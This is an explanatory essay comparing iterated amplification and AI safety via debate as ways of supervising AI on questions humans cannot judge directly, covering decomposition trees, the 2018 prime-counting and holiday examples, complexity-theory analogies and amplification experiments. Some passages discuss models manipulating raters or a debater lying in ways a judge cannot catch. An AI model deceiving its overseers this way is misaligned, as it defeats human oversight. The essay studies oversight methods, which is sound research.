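# Does AI safety via debate need weaker decomposability assumptions than iterated amplification?

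## How amplification and debate each break a question into parts

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI model, and the model then learns to imitate the result (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). Irving and colleagues came across debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both schemes rest on the hope that a question nobody can judge whole will split into smaller questions that somebody can. They differ in who splits the question and how much of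 the result a person has to look at, and Irving and colleagues saw an apparent advantage for debate in this difference.

### Where human judgement runs out

Developers train a model by correcting or scoring its outputs, so they need a source of corrections or scores. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or recognise a robot's good backflip without being able to perform one. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks they called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or guarding a large computer network. No single person can take in everything that bears on such a task. The outcome would eventually show how well the model did, but they estimated that this would take ten years for a transit system.

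One way around this is to score something easier to measure that usually tracks what people want, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that a model trained hard on such a proxy may learn to make things merely look good, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices, several of them open to reasonable disagreement. It also has to follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Li and colleagues think even an expert would find the finished project very difficult to judge directly.

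### A question as a tree

An everyday question shows the parts that both schemes work with. Suppose someone wants to know whether driving to work costs less over a year than taking the train. The question splits like this:

- Is driving cheaper than the train over a year?
  - What does driving cost in a year?
    - What does fuel cost? (900 euros, from last year's receipts)
    - What does parking cost?
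      - What is the daily charge? (5 euros, from the sign at the car park)
      - On how many days does this person drive in? (220, from the calendar)
    - What do insurance and repairs cost? (1,000 euros, from the bills)
  - What does an annual season ticket cost? (2,800 euros, from the railway's website)

Parking comes to 1,100 euros and driving to 3,000, so the train is cheaper by 200.

A decomposition of a question is a set of subquestions, with answers, from which the answer to the question follows. Splitting the question, then its subquestions, until a person can check each part produces a decomposition tree. A leaf is a question that a person can check without splitting it further. This tree has five leaves. A path runs from the original question to one leaf, for example from the comparison to the cost of driving, then to parking, then to the number of days.

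Li and colleagues give "follows" an exact meaning for questions with yes-or-no answers. Everyone agrees beforehand on a simple rule M, which takes a question x, its subquestions y₁, …, yₙ and proposed answers z₁, …, zₙ, and returns an answer to x. For any decomposition that M accepts, M must return the correct answer to x whenever every zᵢ is correct. In the example, M adds up the costs and compares the totals. The definition doesn't guarantee a correct result if any zᵢ is wrong. If somebody enters 120 days instead of 220, parking drops to 600 euros, the cost of driving drops to 2,500, and the car comes out cheaper even though the arithmetic is correct.

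A person can easily check five leaves. But if every question splits into n subquestions and the splitting goes d levels deep, the tree has nᵈ leaves. Ten subquestions at each of six levels make a million leaves, too many for either scheme to show a person.

### One step of iterated amplification

Call the human H and the model X. One training step runs as follows.

1. Developers draw a question from a large pool.
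2. H asks a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and carries on for a fixed number of rounds.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to give that same answer when it meets the question alone, without H and without copies.

For the commuting question, H might ask what driving costs in a year and be told 3,000 euros, then ask about the season ticket and be told 2,800. H answers "the train", and X learns to give that answer directly. Copies of the improved X then answer H's sub-questions in later steps.

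To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and they use it in place of H in most steps. A "questioner" here is whoever or whatever produces the subquestions, whether a person, a model that imitates a person, or a model trained some other way.

X begins by answering at random, so its copies are no help and H can answer only what H could answer unaided. X learns those easy answers, H uses copies of X to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. Repeating this gradually extends X to harder questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network security as an example. At the lowest level, a person can tell whether one line in a log file is suspicious. At a much higher level, a person splits "defend a collection of servers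 and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The method assumes that people can do very small pieces of the task and can break any larger piece into clear smaller components.

Christiano and colleagues thought that the copies need not work together efficiently and that H with several copies only has to do somewhat better than one copy alone, because the model can learn from even a small improvement. They compared this arrangement with human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite politics and conflicting interests that copies of X would not have.

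If each round of imitation were perfect, the process would approach an ideal called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a human can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that every part of this tree of copies is a person trying to give a good answer, which gives some reason to trust the final answer. A real model only approximates HCH, since it must reproduce in a moment what a whole team took a long time to work out, and for some problems this is impossible. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which HCH could play perfectly by assigning a copy to every possible continuation, but a trained model could not.

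In each iteration of amplification, Christiano and colleagues decompose questions by only one level, rather than sending each question down the entire HCH tree and passing the answers back up. In the step above, nobody asks about parking. That question came up earlier, when the pool happened to contain "What does driving cost in a year?" and H split it into fuel, parking and the rest. The tree's decompositions are spread across training, and Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to answer in its own way, which need not resemble the tree.

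This makes training feasible, but it also makes H depend on X's answers to the subquestions. Suppose X learned in that earlier step that driving costs 2,500 euros. H now asks two sensible subquestions, compares the numbers correctly, and answers "driving". X learns the wrong answer from a person who made no mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments. H's stand-in, working with copies of X on questions at one depth, was slightly less accurate than X alone on questions one level easier, because each correct answer required several correct subanswers. If each copy were right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, all five subanswers to a question that needed five would be right only about 95% of the time.

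### One debate

The basic game in Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each model trains to win as often as it can.

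The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched.

In a debate over the commuting question, Alice answers "driving" and puts its cost at 2,500 euros, against 2,800 for the season ticket. Bob answers "the train" and disputes one item in her total, the 600 euros for parking. Alice says parking costs 5 euros a day for 120 days. Bob replies that the commuter drives in on 220 days. The judge counts the days in the calendar and declares Bob the winner without looking at a fuel receipt or an insurance bill.

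The judge can draw a conclusion about Alice's whole case from this one path because Bob was free to attack anywhere. If he had attacked the number of days and been wrong, the judge could reasonably suppose that he had nothing better to attack. Barnes described this to Filan as one debater holding a tree in its head while the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. For the same reason, Irving and colleagues treat dropping a losing point to start another as an admission of defeat.

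Many later protocols make the downward movement from claim to subclaim explicit. In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one to pursue, and repeat the process until they reach something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a code review as an example. One model defends a function by tracing what it does with a given input, and the other disputes a single step of the trace, arguing that a call to a library function doesn't behave as claimed.

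Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. A single debate is weak evidence, since Alice may win only because Bob overlooked an obvious objection. The aim is to train debaters over many debates until lying no longer helps them win. Users can then take the opening answer without reading the argument. Training may not get that far. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that most theoretical work analyses the game between debaters who already know how the judge decides, and that a learner may not find the honest side's winning strategy even if one exists.

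### The claim that debate needs less

The claim that debate makes weaker demands on decomposition has two parts.

Amplification and debate differ partly in how much of the tree people and models have to get right. In amplification, a correct answer at the top depends on correct answers at every level below, so an error anywhere can spread upward. In debate, the judge sees one path through the tree and has to judge only one leaf correctly. This saves checking, but the other leaves still have to be true. An honest debater who argues for the train needs all five figures to be correct, since the opponent may challenge any of them. The judge can avoid checking them all only if the opponent can be relied on to challenge a wrong one.

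The claim also concerns who finds the decomposition. In amplification, the questioner is ordinarily a person or a model that imitates one, so the scheme can use only decompositions that a person would think of. In debate, two strong models propose the decompositions and may find one that no person would have found. The human judge at most has to decide whether a proposed decomposition is valid. Researchers call the first requirement strong factored cognition, under which the human must find the decomposition, and the second weak factored cognition, under which a decomposition tree that a human can verify only has to exist. The difference between the schemes is less firm than this suggests, because Christiano and colleagues already expected that a sufficiently capable X might take over identifying useful subquestions.

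How well the claim holds depends on the problem. Problems differ in who chooses the decomposition and in what must be true of it to get the right answer. The chooser may be a person, a hand-written program, a model that imitates a person, or a debater with a reason to mislead. It might be enough that a good decomposition exists, or somebody might have to find it within a limited budget, or it might have to give the right answer even when a few leaves (the lowest-level subquestions) are answered wrongly.

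The tree may contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose Bob knows from the commuter's bank balance that driving costs more than 2,500 euros, but cannot tell which item is too low. He can check every item if the tree has five leaves, but if it has a million he can only guess, and a judge who follows him down a randomly chosen path will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that they had hoped debaters could vouch for an enormous tree by visiting small parts of it, but lost much of that confidence after watching people debate physics problems. They suspect that the same difficulty limits amplification, where H would receive the wrong figure as an ordinary subanswer, with no opponent to object.

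## Counting primes and choosing a holiday: the 2018 argument for debate

Irving and colleagues argued for debate with two examples, counting prime numbers and choosing a holiday. In the first, the judge tests one number instead of all of them. In the second, a debater picks out the one comparison that matters among many. They then matched the parts of debate to those of amplification and concluded that changing how amplification trains its questioner would remove debate's advantage.

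### Seven primes below 16

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and they repeat this with that half until the range holds a single number.

| Halving | Alice is defending | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
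| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 primes in 0–15 | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 8–15 | 8–11: 1, 12–15: 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 12–15 | 12–13: 1, 14–15: 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 14–15 | 14: 0, 15: 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks four small sums (4 + 3 = 7, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1) and then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

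Alice would have lost however she split her total. Her two counts must add up to seven and the true counts add up to six, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she had claimed five primes below 8 and two above, Bob would have gone to the lower half. The same holds at every later halving, until she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, she would have passed whatever test Bob led the judge to, so her best opening claim is the true count.

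Somebody working through the whole tree would test all 16 numbers. For the primes below 2ⁿ, the debate takes n halvings and one test, while the tree takes 2ⁿ tests. With n = 40, that is 40 halvings and one test compared with about 1.1 trillion tests. Faster ways of counting primes exist, but the best one Irving and colleagues cite still takes time that grows roughly as the square root of 2ⁿ.

This example has little bearing on who finds the decomposition, because anyone would think of halving the range. Christiano and colleagues used a similar split in one of their test tasks for amplification, where a model sums a function's values over every input that fits a pattern by adding the totals for two narrower patterns.

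To count primes by amplification, H would ask how many lie in each half of the range and add the answers, relying on what the model has already learned about smaller ranges. With n = 40 the tree contains about 2.2 trillion ranges, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. An error deep in the tree may never come up in training, but a debater who benefits from exposing it can steer towards it. A LessWrong user replying to a comment by Irving saw this as debate's main advantage and said it had been their main argument for debate in 2015.

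### What Bob has to know

This depends on Bob choosing a false half every time. Suppose he knows that seven is too many but doesn't know where the extra prime is, so he guesses. If Alice has lied about only one of the 16 numbers, he reaches it only if all four guesses are right, which happens in about one debate in 16. With 2⁴⁰ numbers, he reaches it in about one debate in 1.1 trillion. In all the other debates he ends at a number Alice told the truth about, so she passes the test and her false total is accepted.

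Being right at most steps isn't enough for Bob in a long debate either. If he picks the false half 90% of the time, independently at each step, he gets all 40 halvings right about 1.5% of the time. At 99%, he gets them all right about 67% of the time.

To pick correctly, Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains, which is the original problem at half the size. This is easy if he can solve the original problem, because the number of primes in a range is the number below its top minus the number below its bottom. If he caught the false total by counting, he can use the same method on each half. For many other questions, being able to recognize a false answer isn't enough to locate the error. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, people could tell that a conclusion was false but couldn't find the false step.

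Irving and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so each always knows when the other makes a false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls that assumption too strong, and later protocols are designed to work with a weaker one.

For real models, Irving and colleagues relied on the two debaters being about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes, which they thought would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In the prime-counting example, Bob might see from Alice's activations that she made up her total but still not know which half to attack.

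"AI safety via debate" also proposes that, when a question is too hard for both debaters, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If the question is who wins a long board game, for example, Alice can claim that the game won't be over within 100 moves and show it by holding out for 100 moves. The paper concedes that developers may not notice cases where Alice should admit ignorance but Bob can't win by pointing that out.

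### One comparison among a thousand places

In the second example, the question is "Where should I go on vacation?" and Alice answers "Alaska" while Bob answers "Bali". If the judge can correctly compare any two places, the debate can stop there. Bob wins if he names a better place than Alice does, so Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best one. The judge makes one comparison, however many places there are.

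In amplification, H would have to build the answer up from parts. With a thousand places and two subquestions at a time, H asks for the best of the first 500 and the best of the other 500, then compares the two. Each 500 splits into two groups of 250, and so on down to single places. That takes ten levels, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the tree contains 999 comparisons. Doubling the number of places adds one level. In his LessWrong comment, Irving contrasted debates of depth O(1), which doesn't grow with the number of places, with amplification trees of depth O(log n).

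Ten levels of amplification are not many, and a million places would need only twenty. Debate also needs fewer levels only on questions that one counterexample can settle. Bob can show that Alaska isn't the best place by naming a better one, but a count of primes depends on every part of the range, so debate needs as many halvings as amplification. The holiday example matters more because Bob has to search all the places and find the best one in a single move. If he has never heard of the best place, a worse answer from Alice may stand.

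The judge may not be able to compare Alaska with Bali immediately. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice replies that Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as the choice seemed clear would have picked Bali after the second statement and Alaska after the third. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. So the debate has depth two only if the judge can compare the destinations without help.

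The judge's comparisons also have to be consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob can beat whichever of the three Alice names.

### Answerer, Questioner and Checker

To compare the two schemes, Irving and colleagues divided amplification into three components. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner produces subquestions, and the Checker combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues had treated the last two as one. Each component has a counterpart in debate:

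| Job | Amplification | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the question | Answerer, which learns from the answers the Checker puts together | Alice, who trains to win |
| Decide what to examine | Questioner, which learns to ask what a person would ask | Bob, who trains to beat Alice |
| Decide what follows | Checker, a person or a model imitating one | Judge, a person or a model imitating one |

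Debate therefore has two strong models and one stand-in for a person. Amplification has one strong model and two stand-ins.

Suppose the Answerer says "Alaska", and the only better place is an island that few people have heard of. A Questioner that imitates people asks about Bali and Hawaii but misses the island, so "Alaska" stands. In debate, Bob earns his reward by beating Alice, so he has a reason to find the island. Once he names it, the judge only has to compare it with Alaska. Irving and colleagues saw this as debate's advantage. The method works even when finding a subquestion that would expose a wrong answer is "superhumanly difficult", for instance because there are too many possible subquestions for a person to search.

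They also gave the counterargument. Developers could train the Questioner adversarially, rewarding it for questions that help the Checker reveal inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner would then have the same reason as Bob to look for the island, so debate would lose its advantage.

"AI safety via debate" also compares the assumptions behind the two methods. Debate assumes the paper's central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Ordinary amplification assumes that, with a human judge and a human questioner, lying is harder than questioning a lie. Once developers train the questioner adversarially, amplification's assumption no longer involves a human questioner and is nearly the same as debate's. The 2018 argument therefore favours a questioner with an incentive to find errors over one that imitates people. Debate always includes such a questioner, and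 amplification can include one too.

Another objection to debate's claimed advantage in the LessWrong exchange is that H can leave the choice of subquestions to a copy of the model. Wei Dai, a participant, tested this objection on the problem of breaking a cryptosystem. Wei Dai suggested that in amplification by imitation H would need to know how to split up the search for an attack, which might take an expert, while in debate H would only have to recognise an attack that works.

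Someone disputed this in a reply. H could ask copies of the model for two attempts, add a random candidate and keep whichever of the three H judges best. Amplification would then be copying reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from whatever earns a reward. The person replying called this way of breaking down the task dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it might introduce a model that optimises for the wrong thing, and wanted a safer one. The method does get round the human questioner, but it gives up the pure imitation that had made amplification seem less adversarial than debate. Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that feature anyway.

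Even with an adversarial Questioner, amplification and debate still differ, and Christiano and colleagues thought the largest difference was who answers the subquestions. In amplification an independent copy of the model answers them, while in debate a debater does so while defending an answer to the original question. Alice claimed three primes between 8 and 15 because she needed a total of seven. A fresh copy of the model, asked only about that range, isn't defending a total and may well answer two. If all copies have learned the same wrong count, though, their independence doesn't help.

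Debate also gives feedback on a whole game, while amplification gives it on each step. Irving and colleagues called the equivalence between the two methods "far from exact" but thought developers could adjust such features in either direction, for example by training debaters partly on statements written by people.

### Why both schemes reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues supported the comparison with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the person with an algorithm H whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the question's length n, such as n² or n³. They assumed the AI models could compute anything and asked which problems each way of using H can solve.

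H alone can solve the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one model proposes a solution and H checks it, the two can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A debate of two moves decides whether there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. In the holiday example, x is Alice's place and y is any place Bob might name against it. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Prime counting is in PSPACE because a computer can go through all 2ⁿ numbers one by one, keeping only a running total.

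PSPACE has two equivalent definitions, and Irving and colleagues matched one to each scheme. Debate corresponds to adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, where a procedure calls itself on subproblems. A game shows why the definitions agree. The question "Can Alice win from here?" splits into the same question about each possible next position, so a game is also a decomposition tree. Searching the tree may take exponential time, but the computer only has to remember its current path and the results it needs along the way. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers persuading a polynomial-time checker back to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

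Debate and amplification are equally powerful only if the amplification tree can get deeper as the problem grows. The difference in the holiday example appears when the depth is fixed. If H asks polynomially many subquestions at each point, a tree of fixed depth contains only polynomially many questions. A computer could work through them in polynomial time, so amplification can solve only problems in P. A two-move debate can already solve every problem in NP and, most researchers believe, more. When the depth can grow, amplification can search 2ⁿ places by repeatedly halving the set. This takes n levels, which is within a polynomial limit, and does the searching that Bob does in one move.

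Amplification can in theory go further if its depth has no polynomial limit. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* argues that an idealised form of amplification can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE.

The theorem is limited evidence about human judges because it lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, which nobody can do with a person. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that, at least in theory, the judge's limits need not restrict the models.

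*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later reduced the judge's part further, showing that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits. Alice writes out every step of the computation that the judge would otherwise do, and Bob points to one wrong step. For a computation with 1,024 elementary steps, the judge reads 13 bits, of which 10 are Bob's pointer, one is Alice's value for that step and two are the step's inputs. Alice still has to write out all 1,024 values and Bob has to find the wrong one, and the proof again assumes that both are all-powerful.

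### Where checking one path fails

Halving also works for a long simulation if each step has only one possible result. Alice gives the state halfway through and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until the judge has a single step to check.

Irving and colleagues pointed out that this fails when the steps are random. Suppose the question is where a walker will typically end up after 1,000 steps, each to the left or right on the toss of a coin. Alice describes a walk in which every toss comes up heads and the walker ends 1,000 steps to the right. Bob knows this is extremely unlikely, but whichever half he challenges at each stage, the judge ends up checking a single toss that could have come up heads. With the primes, Bob needed to know which half was false. Here neither half contains a false step, so his knowledge doesn't help him in this protocol.

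The designers could fix the random numbers in advance, making the simulation deterministic. The PSPACE result would then apply, but Irving and colleagues thought that real models probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small changes have large effects. Bob might instead point to something that chance should have evened out, such as the share of heads, but they doubted that such evidence always exists. He might also present another plausible run that leads to a different answer. This could fairly show that a single run doesn't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could also use it against a reasonable run.

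They left the problem open. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a later protocol in which Alice states the probability of each next bit of a random computation. The judge settles a dispute over one of these probabilities with help from a source of random samples.

Statistics cause a milder problem. To debate the average of a million measurements, Alice and Bob have to halve the data about twenty times, so the debate takes more steps than the one about the holiday. They must also be able to compute the average of each subset and describe the subsets in a way the judge can follow.

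Conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence are harder still to debate. In Irving and colleagues' game, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. The game's rule works if Alice's conclusion needs every point to be true. If her points are individually weak and only jointly convincing, showing that one of them is weak proves little. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. They wanted experiments before trusting this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

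Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate in which the debaters can only reveal true facts and the judge will hear only a fixed number of them. If the question is whether 20 facts all hold, and they do, the honest debater has to reveal all 20 while the opponent reveals unrelated facts. If the question is whether an odd number of them hold, a single unrevealed fact can leave the judge assigning 50% to each answer.

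Both questions become easy if Alice can make claims about the whole. If she says all 20 hold, Bob has to name one that doesn't. If she says an odd number hold, she has to say "odd" or "even" for each half, and Bob pursues the half she mislabeled, as he did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey thought such high-level claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can later refute, seemed critical to debate's success.

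*AI safety via debate* also analyses independent pieces of evidence, whose effects on the judge add up on a logarithmic scale of the odds. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest evidence first, and the judge's error depends on the evidence each side had no time to reveal. Suppose the odds start even, three facts each double the odds in favour, and one fact divides them by four. All the evidence together gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour. If each debater can reveal only one fact, the judge ends at 1 to 2, on the wrong side. With up to two facts each, the judge ends at even odds, and with up to three each, at the correct 2 to 1.

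For debates too short to cover all the evidence, Irving and colleagues proposed letting one debater summarise it and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but weren't sure about other cases. Suppose two of the three facts in favour are newspaper reports that rely on the same witness. Each report on its own doubles the odds, as Alice says, but together they should count for little more than one. Bob would have to challenge the way she combines the reports rather than either report, and the judge would have to understand why the shared witness matters. Irving and colleagues thought that in more complex cases a debater might be unable to convince the judge that the right way of combining the evidence was sound.

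## Amplification when a program or a person supplies the decomposition

In the first tests of amplification, in 2018, Christiano and colleagues wrote a program by hand to ask the subquestions and combine the answers, and it always split questions soundly. In later experiments by a non-profit, people did this work and found it hard, even when the question was about a single music review.

### Five puzzles and a program

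Christiano and colleagues trained a model, X, on five kinds of puzzle. In each, X received a set of facts and answered questions about them.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated reshuffling | Where does an item end up after k rounds of a fixed reshuffling? | Ask about half the rounds, then the other half, and look up one more round if k is odd | 7,000 |
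| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the values it mentions, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Ask for the sums over two narrower patterns and add them | 10,000 |
| Finding a label | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
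| Shortest path | How many steps lead from x to y in a network? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

These calls trained a second model to imitate the program. The imitator and copies of X then produced the answers that X learned from. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. X learned almost as fast through amplification, but it used about twice as much computation per question because each training answer took 3 to 10 calls to X and to the imitator.

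Amplification reduced the expert's work, since the program supplied thousands of sample decompositions instead of millions of solved puzzles. Christiano and colleagues expected a similar reduction on realistic tasks, because decomposing a question with X's help is easier than solving it without that help. They also expected to need many more samples once the imitator had to copy a person.

### Thirteen rounds as six, six and one

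In a small version of the reshuffling puzzle, eight people sit in numbered seats, and each time a bell rings they all move according to a fixed rule: 1 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 to 1. The task is to find where the person who starts in seat 1 is sitting after 13 bells.

1. The program asks X where seat 1 leads after 6 bells. X answers 4.
2. The program asks X where seat 4 leads after 6 bells. X answers 5.
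3. The program looks up where seat 5 leads after one bell, which is 7.

X then learns to answer "7" when given only the whole question. The program can't write its second question until it has the first answer.

Now suppose X gets the first subquestion wrong and answers 6. The program asks where seat 6 leads after 6 bells, gets the correct answer, 7, looks up one more move and arrives at 4. Because no two seats lead to the same seat, one wrong answer always makes the result wrong if the rest are right. The program can't detect the error, since seat 6 looks as plausible as seat 4, so it relies on every subanswer being right.

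X learned about 6 bells earlier, from two questions about 3 bells, and about 3 bells from three lookups. Expanding the whole tree for 13 bells would take 13 lookups, which is no better than following the person around the room. The scheme helps only because X has learned to answer the middle questions in one step, so it depends on how well X learned them.

The longest version has 63 rounds, which split into 31, 31 and 1, then each 31 into 15, 15 and 1, and so on down to 3. Suppose X makes a new, independent error 1% of the time at each level it learns to imitate. It would then be right 99% of the time on 3 rounds, 97% on 7, 93% on 15, 86% on 31 and 73% on 63. In the experiment X did much better than this calculation might suggest, but it had the advantages of sound splits and lookups that always returned the truth.

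Bad suggestions from X do less harm in the shortest-path puzzle because the program can reject some of them. The program doesn't know the route, so it asks X for the first point on it and looks up whether that point is next to x. If it isn't, the program returns a question mark instead of a number. However, it can't detect a real neighbour that leads to a longer route. To improve the suggestions, the program also gathers two candidates, one from X and the other either from X or at random, and keeps the one X judges closer to the destination. The proposal to try several candidates and keep the best, in the exchange with Wei Dai about codebreaking, used much the same procedure. The program still decides which questions to ask, but X supplies the intermediate point that divides the route.

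### What the program couldn't test

Christiano and colleagues conceded that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also don't show whether a model could learn the messier splits that people would make. OpenAI said it left people out because a human source of training answers would introduce complications, and that it planned to include them later. The puzzles also had answers that a computer could work out, so the researchers could measure how well X did, which nobody can do for the questions amplification is meant for.

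Another condition is that the pool of questions X trains on must include every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. The researchers could meet this condition by design. For the reshuffling puzzle, they chose the range of k first, so that 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 rounds each made up a fifth of the questions. If they had picked k uniformly from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have had 32 rounds or more and only about 3% would have had 2 or 3, even though every longer question depends on the short ones.

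Anyone can list a program's subquestions in advance, but when a person supplies the decomposition, the system's designer has to guess what they will ask or keep adding their subquestions to the training pool as they come up. Christiano and colleagues left this task to the designer. Debate has less of this problem because the debaters train on whatever subclaims they raise while playing, though they can still miss a subclaim that neither has learned to raise.

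### Helping "at all"

Amplification may still work if people can't split every hard question into parts that settle it. OpenAI's announcement assumed that people can break up any piece of a task, but in their paper, Christiano and colleagues assumed only that a human, H, working with several copies of the model, X, does better than one copy alone. A 10% improvement from using ten copies is enough.

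Their main example is a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask three things to begin with:

- Which design is more useful? This leads to questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, capacity at the bottlenecks, and how often the service would break down.
- Which costs more? This leads to comparable projects, maintenance, disruption during construction, and how to weigh costs now against costs later.
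- What could go wrong with each design?

None of these is decisive alone, and combining them takes value judgements, such as how much money a shorter wait for one district is worth. The researchers hoped X would learn to make those judgements too. If H never asks about maintenance, the answer may be worse, but it may still be better than a single copy's snap judgement.

Partial answers can help with the transit question in a way they can't with the seat puzzle. A decent estimate of construction costs improves a judgement about two transit designs even if nobody has looked at maintenance, but knowing where seat 1 leads after 6 bells doesn't improve a guess about 13 bells unless the other steps follow. So helping "at all" is a much weaker demand than a complete decomposition when considerations add up, but the two demands are nearly the same when everything has to be right.

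The weaker requirement has to hold in every round, though. Suppose ability is a single number and each round of amplification improves on X by 10%. If X imitates the result perfectly, it becomes ten times as good after 25 rounds. If it loses 4% in each imitation, it needs 43 rounds. If it loses 10%, it never becomes ten times as good, because 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99 and it gets slightly worse each round. X also stops improving if it reaches a level at which H can't get more out of several copies than out of one, even if the earlier rounds went well. A person therefore has to find a useful split at every level of difficulty on the way up, but doesn't have to split the hardest question into parts that settle it.

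H also decides whether a subanswer helped. Christiano and colleagues wrote that with an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a person's decomposition, since an AI could search for whatever predicted the measure best. Without one, the decomposition defines the task, so H's way of splitting the question and weighing the subanswers is also the standard for a better answer. Suppose H asks about costs and capacity but never about flooding, and therefore prefers the design with the long tunnel. X learns that answer, and nothing in training marks it as a mistake. H could ask a copy of X to search for risks, but the copy finds only what it has learned to find. A questioner rewarded for exposing errors, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would have more reason to look.

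Their other defences concern efficiency more than correctness. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team couldn't share out, like the 13 bells. X also needn't follow the decomposition after training, and solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But X learned its answers from the decomposition, so they also miss whatever H overlooked.

The last defence is that a sufficiently capable X might choose the subquestions itself. Amplification would then no longer be limited to the subquestions H can think of unaided. The original assumption that people can find good splits would also matter less than whether X has learned to find them.

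Eliezer Yudkowsky of the AI safety institute MIRI doubted that small contributions add up this way. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* he wrote that he didn't see how a large number of "not-so-bright agents" could together produce a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of a general AI that none of them understood. Christiano answered that he wanted to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that increases ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. This reply mostly addresses safety and leaves open whether the combination gains enough ability, which was Yudkowsky's question.

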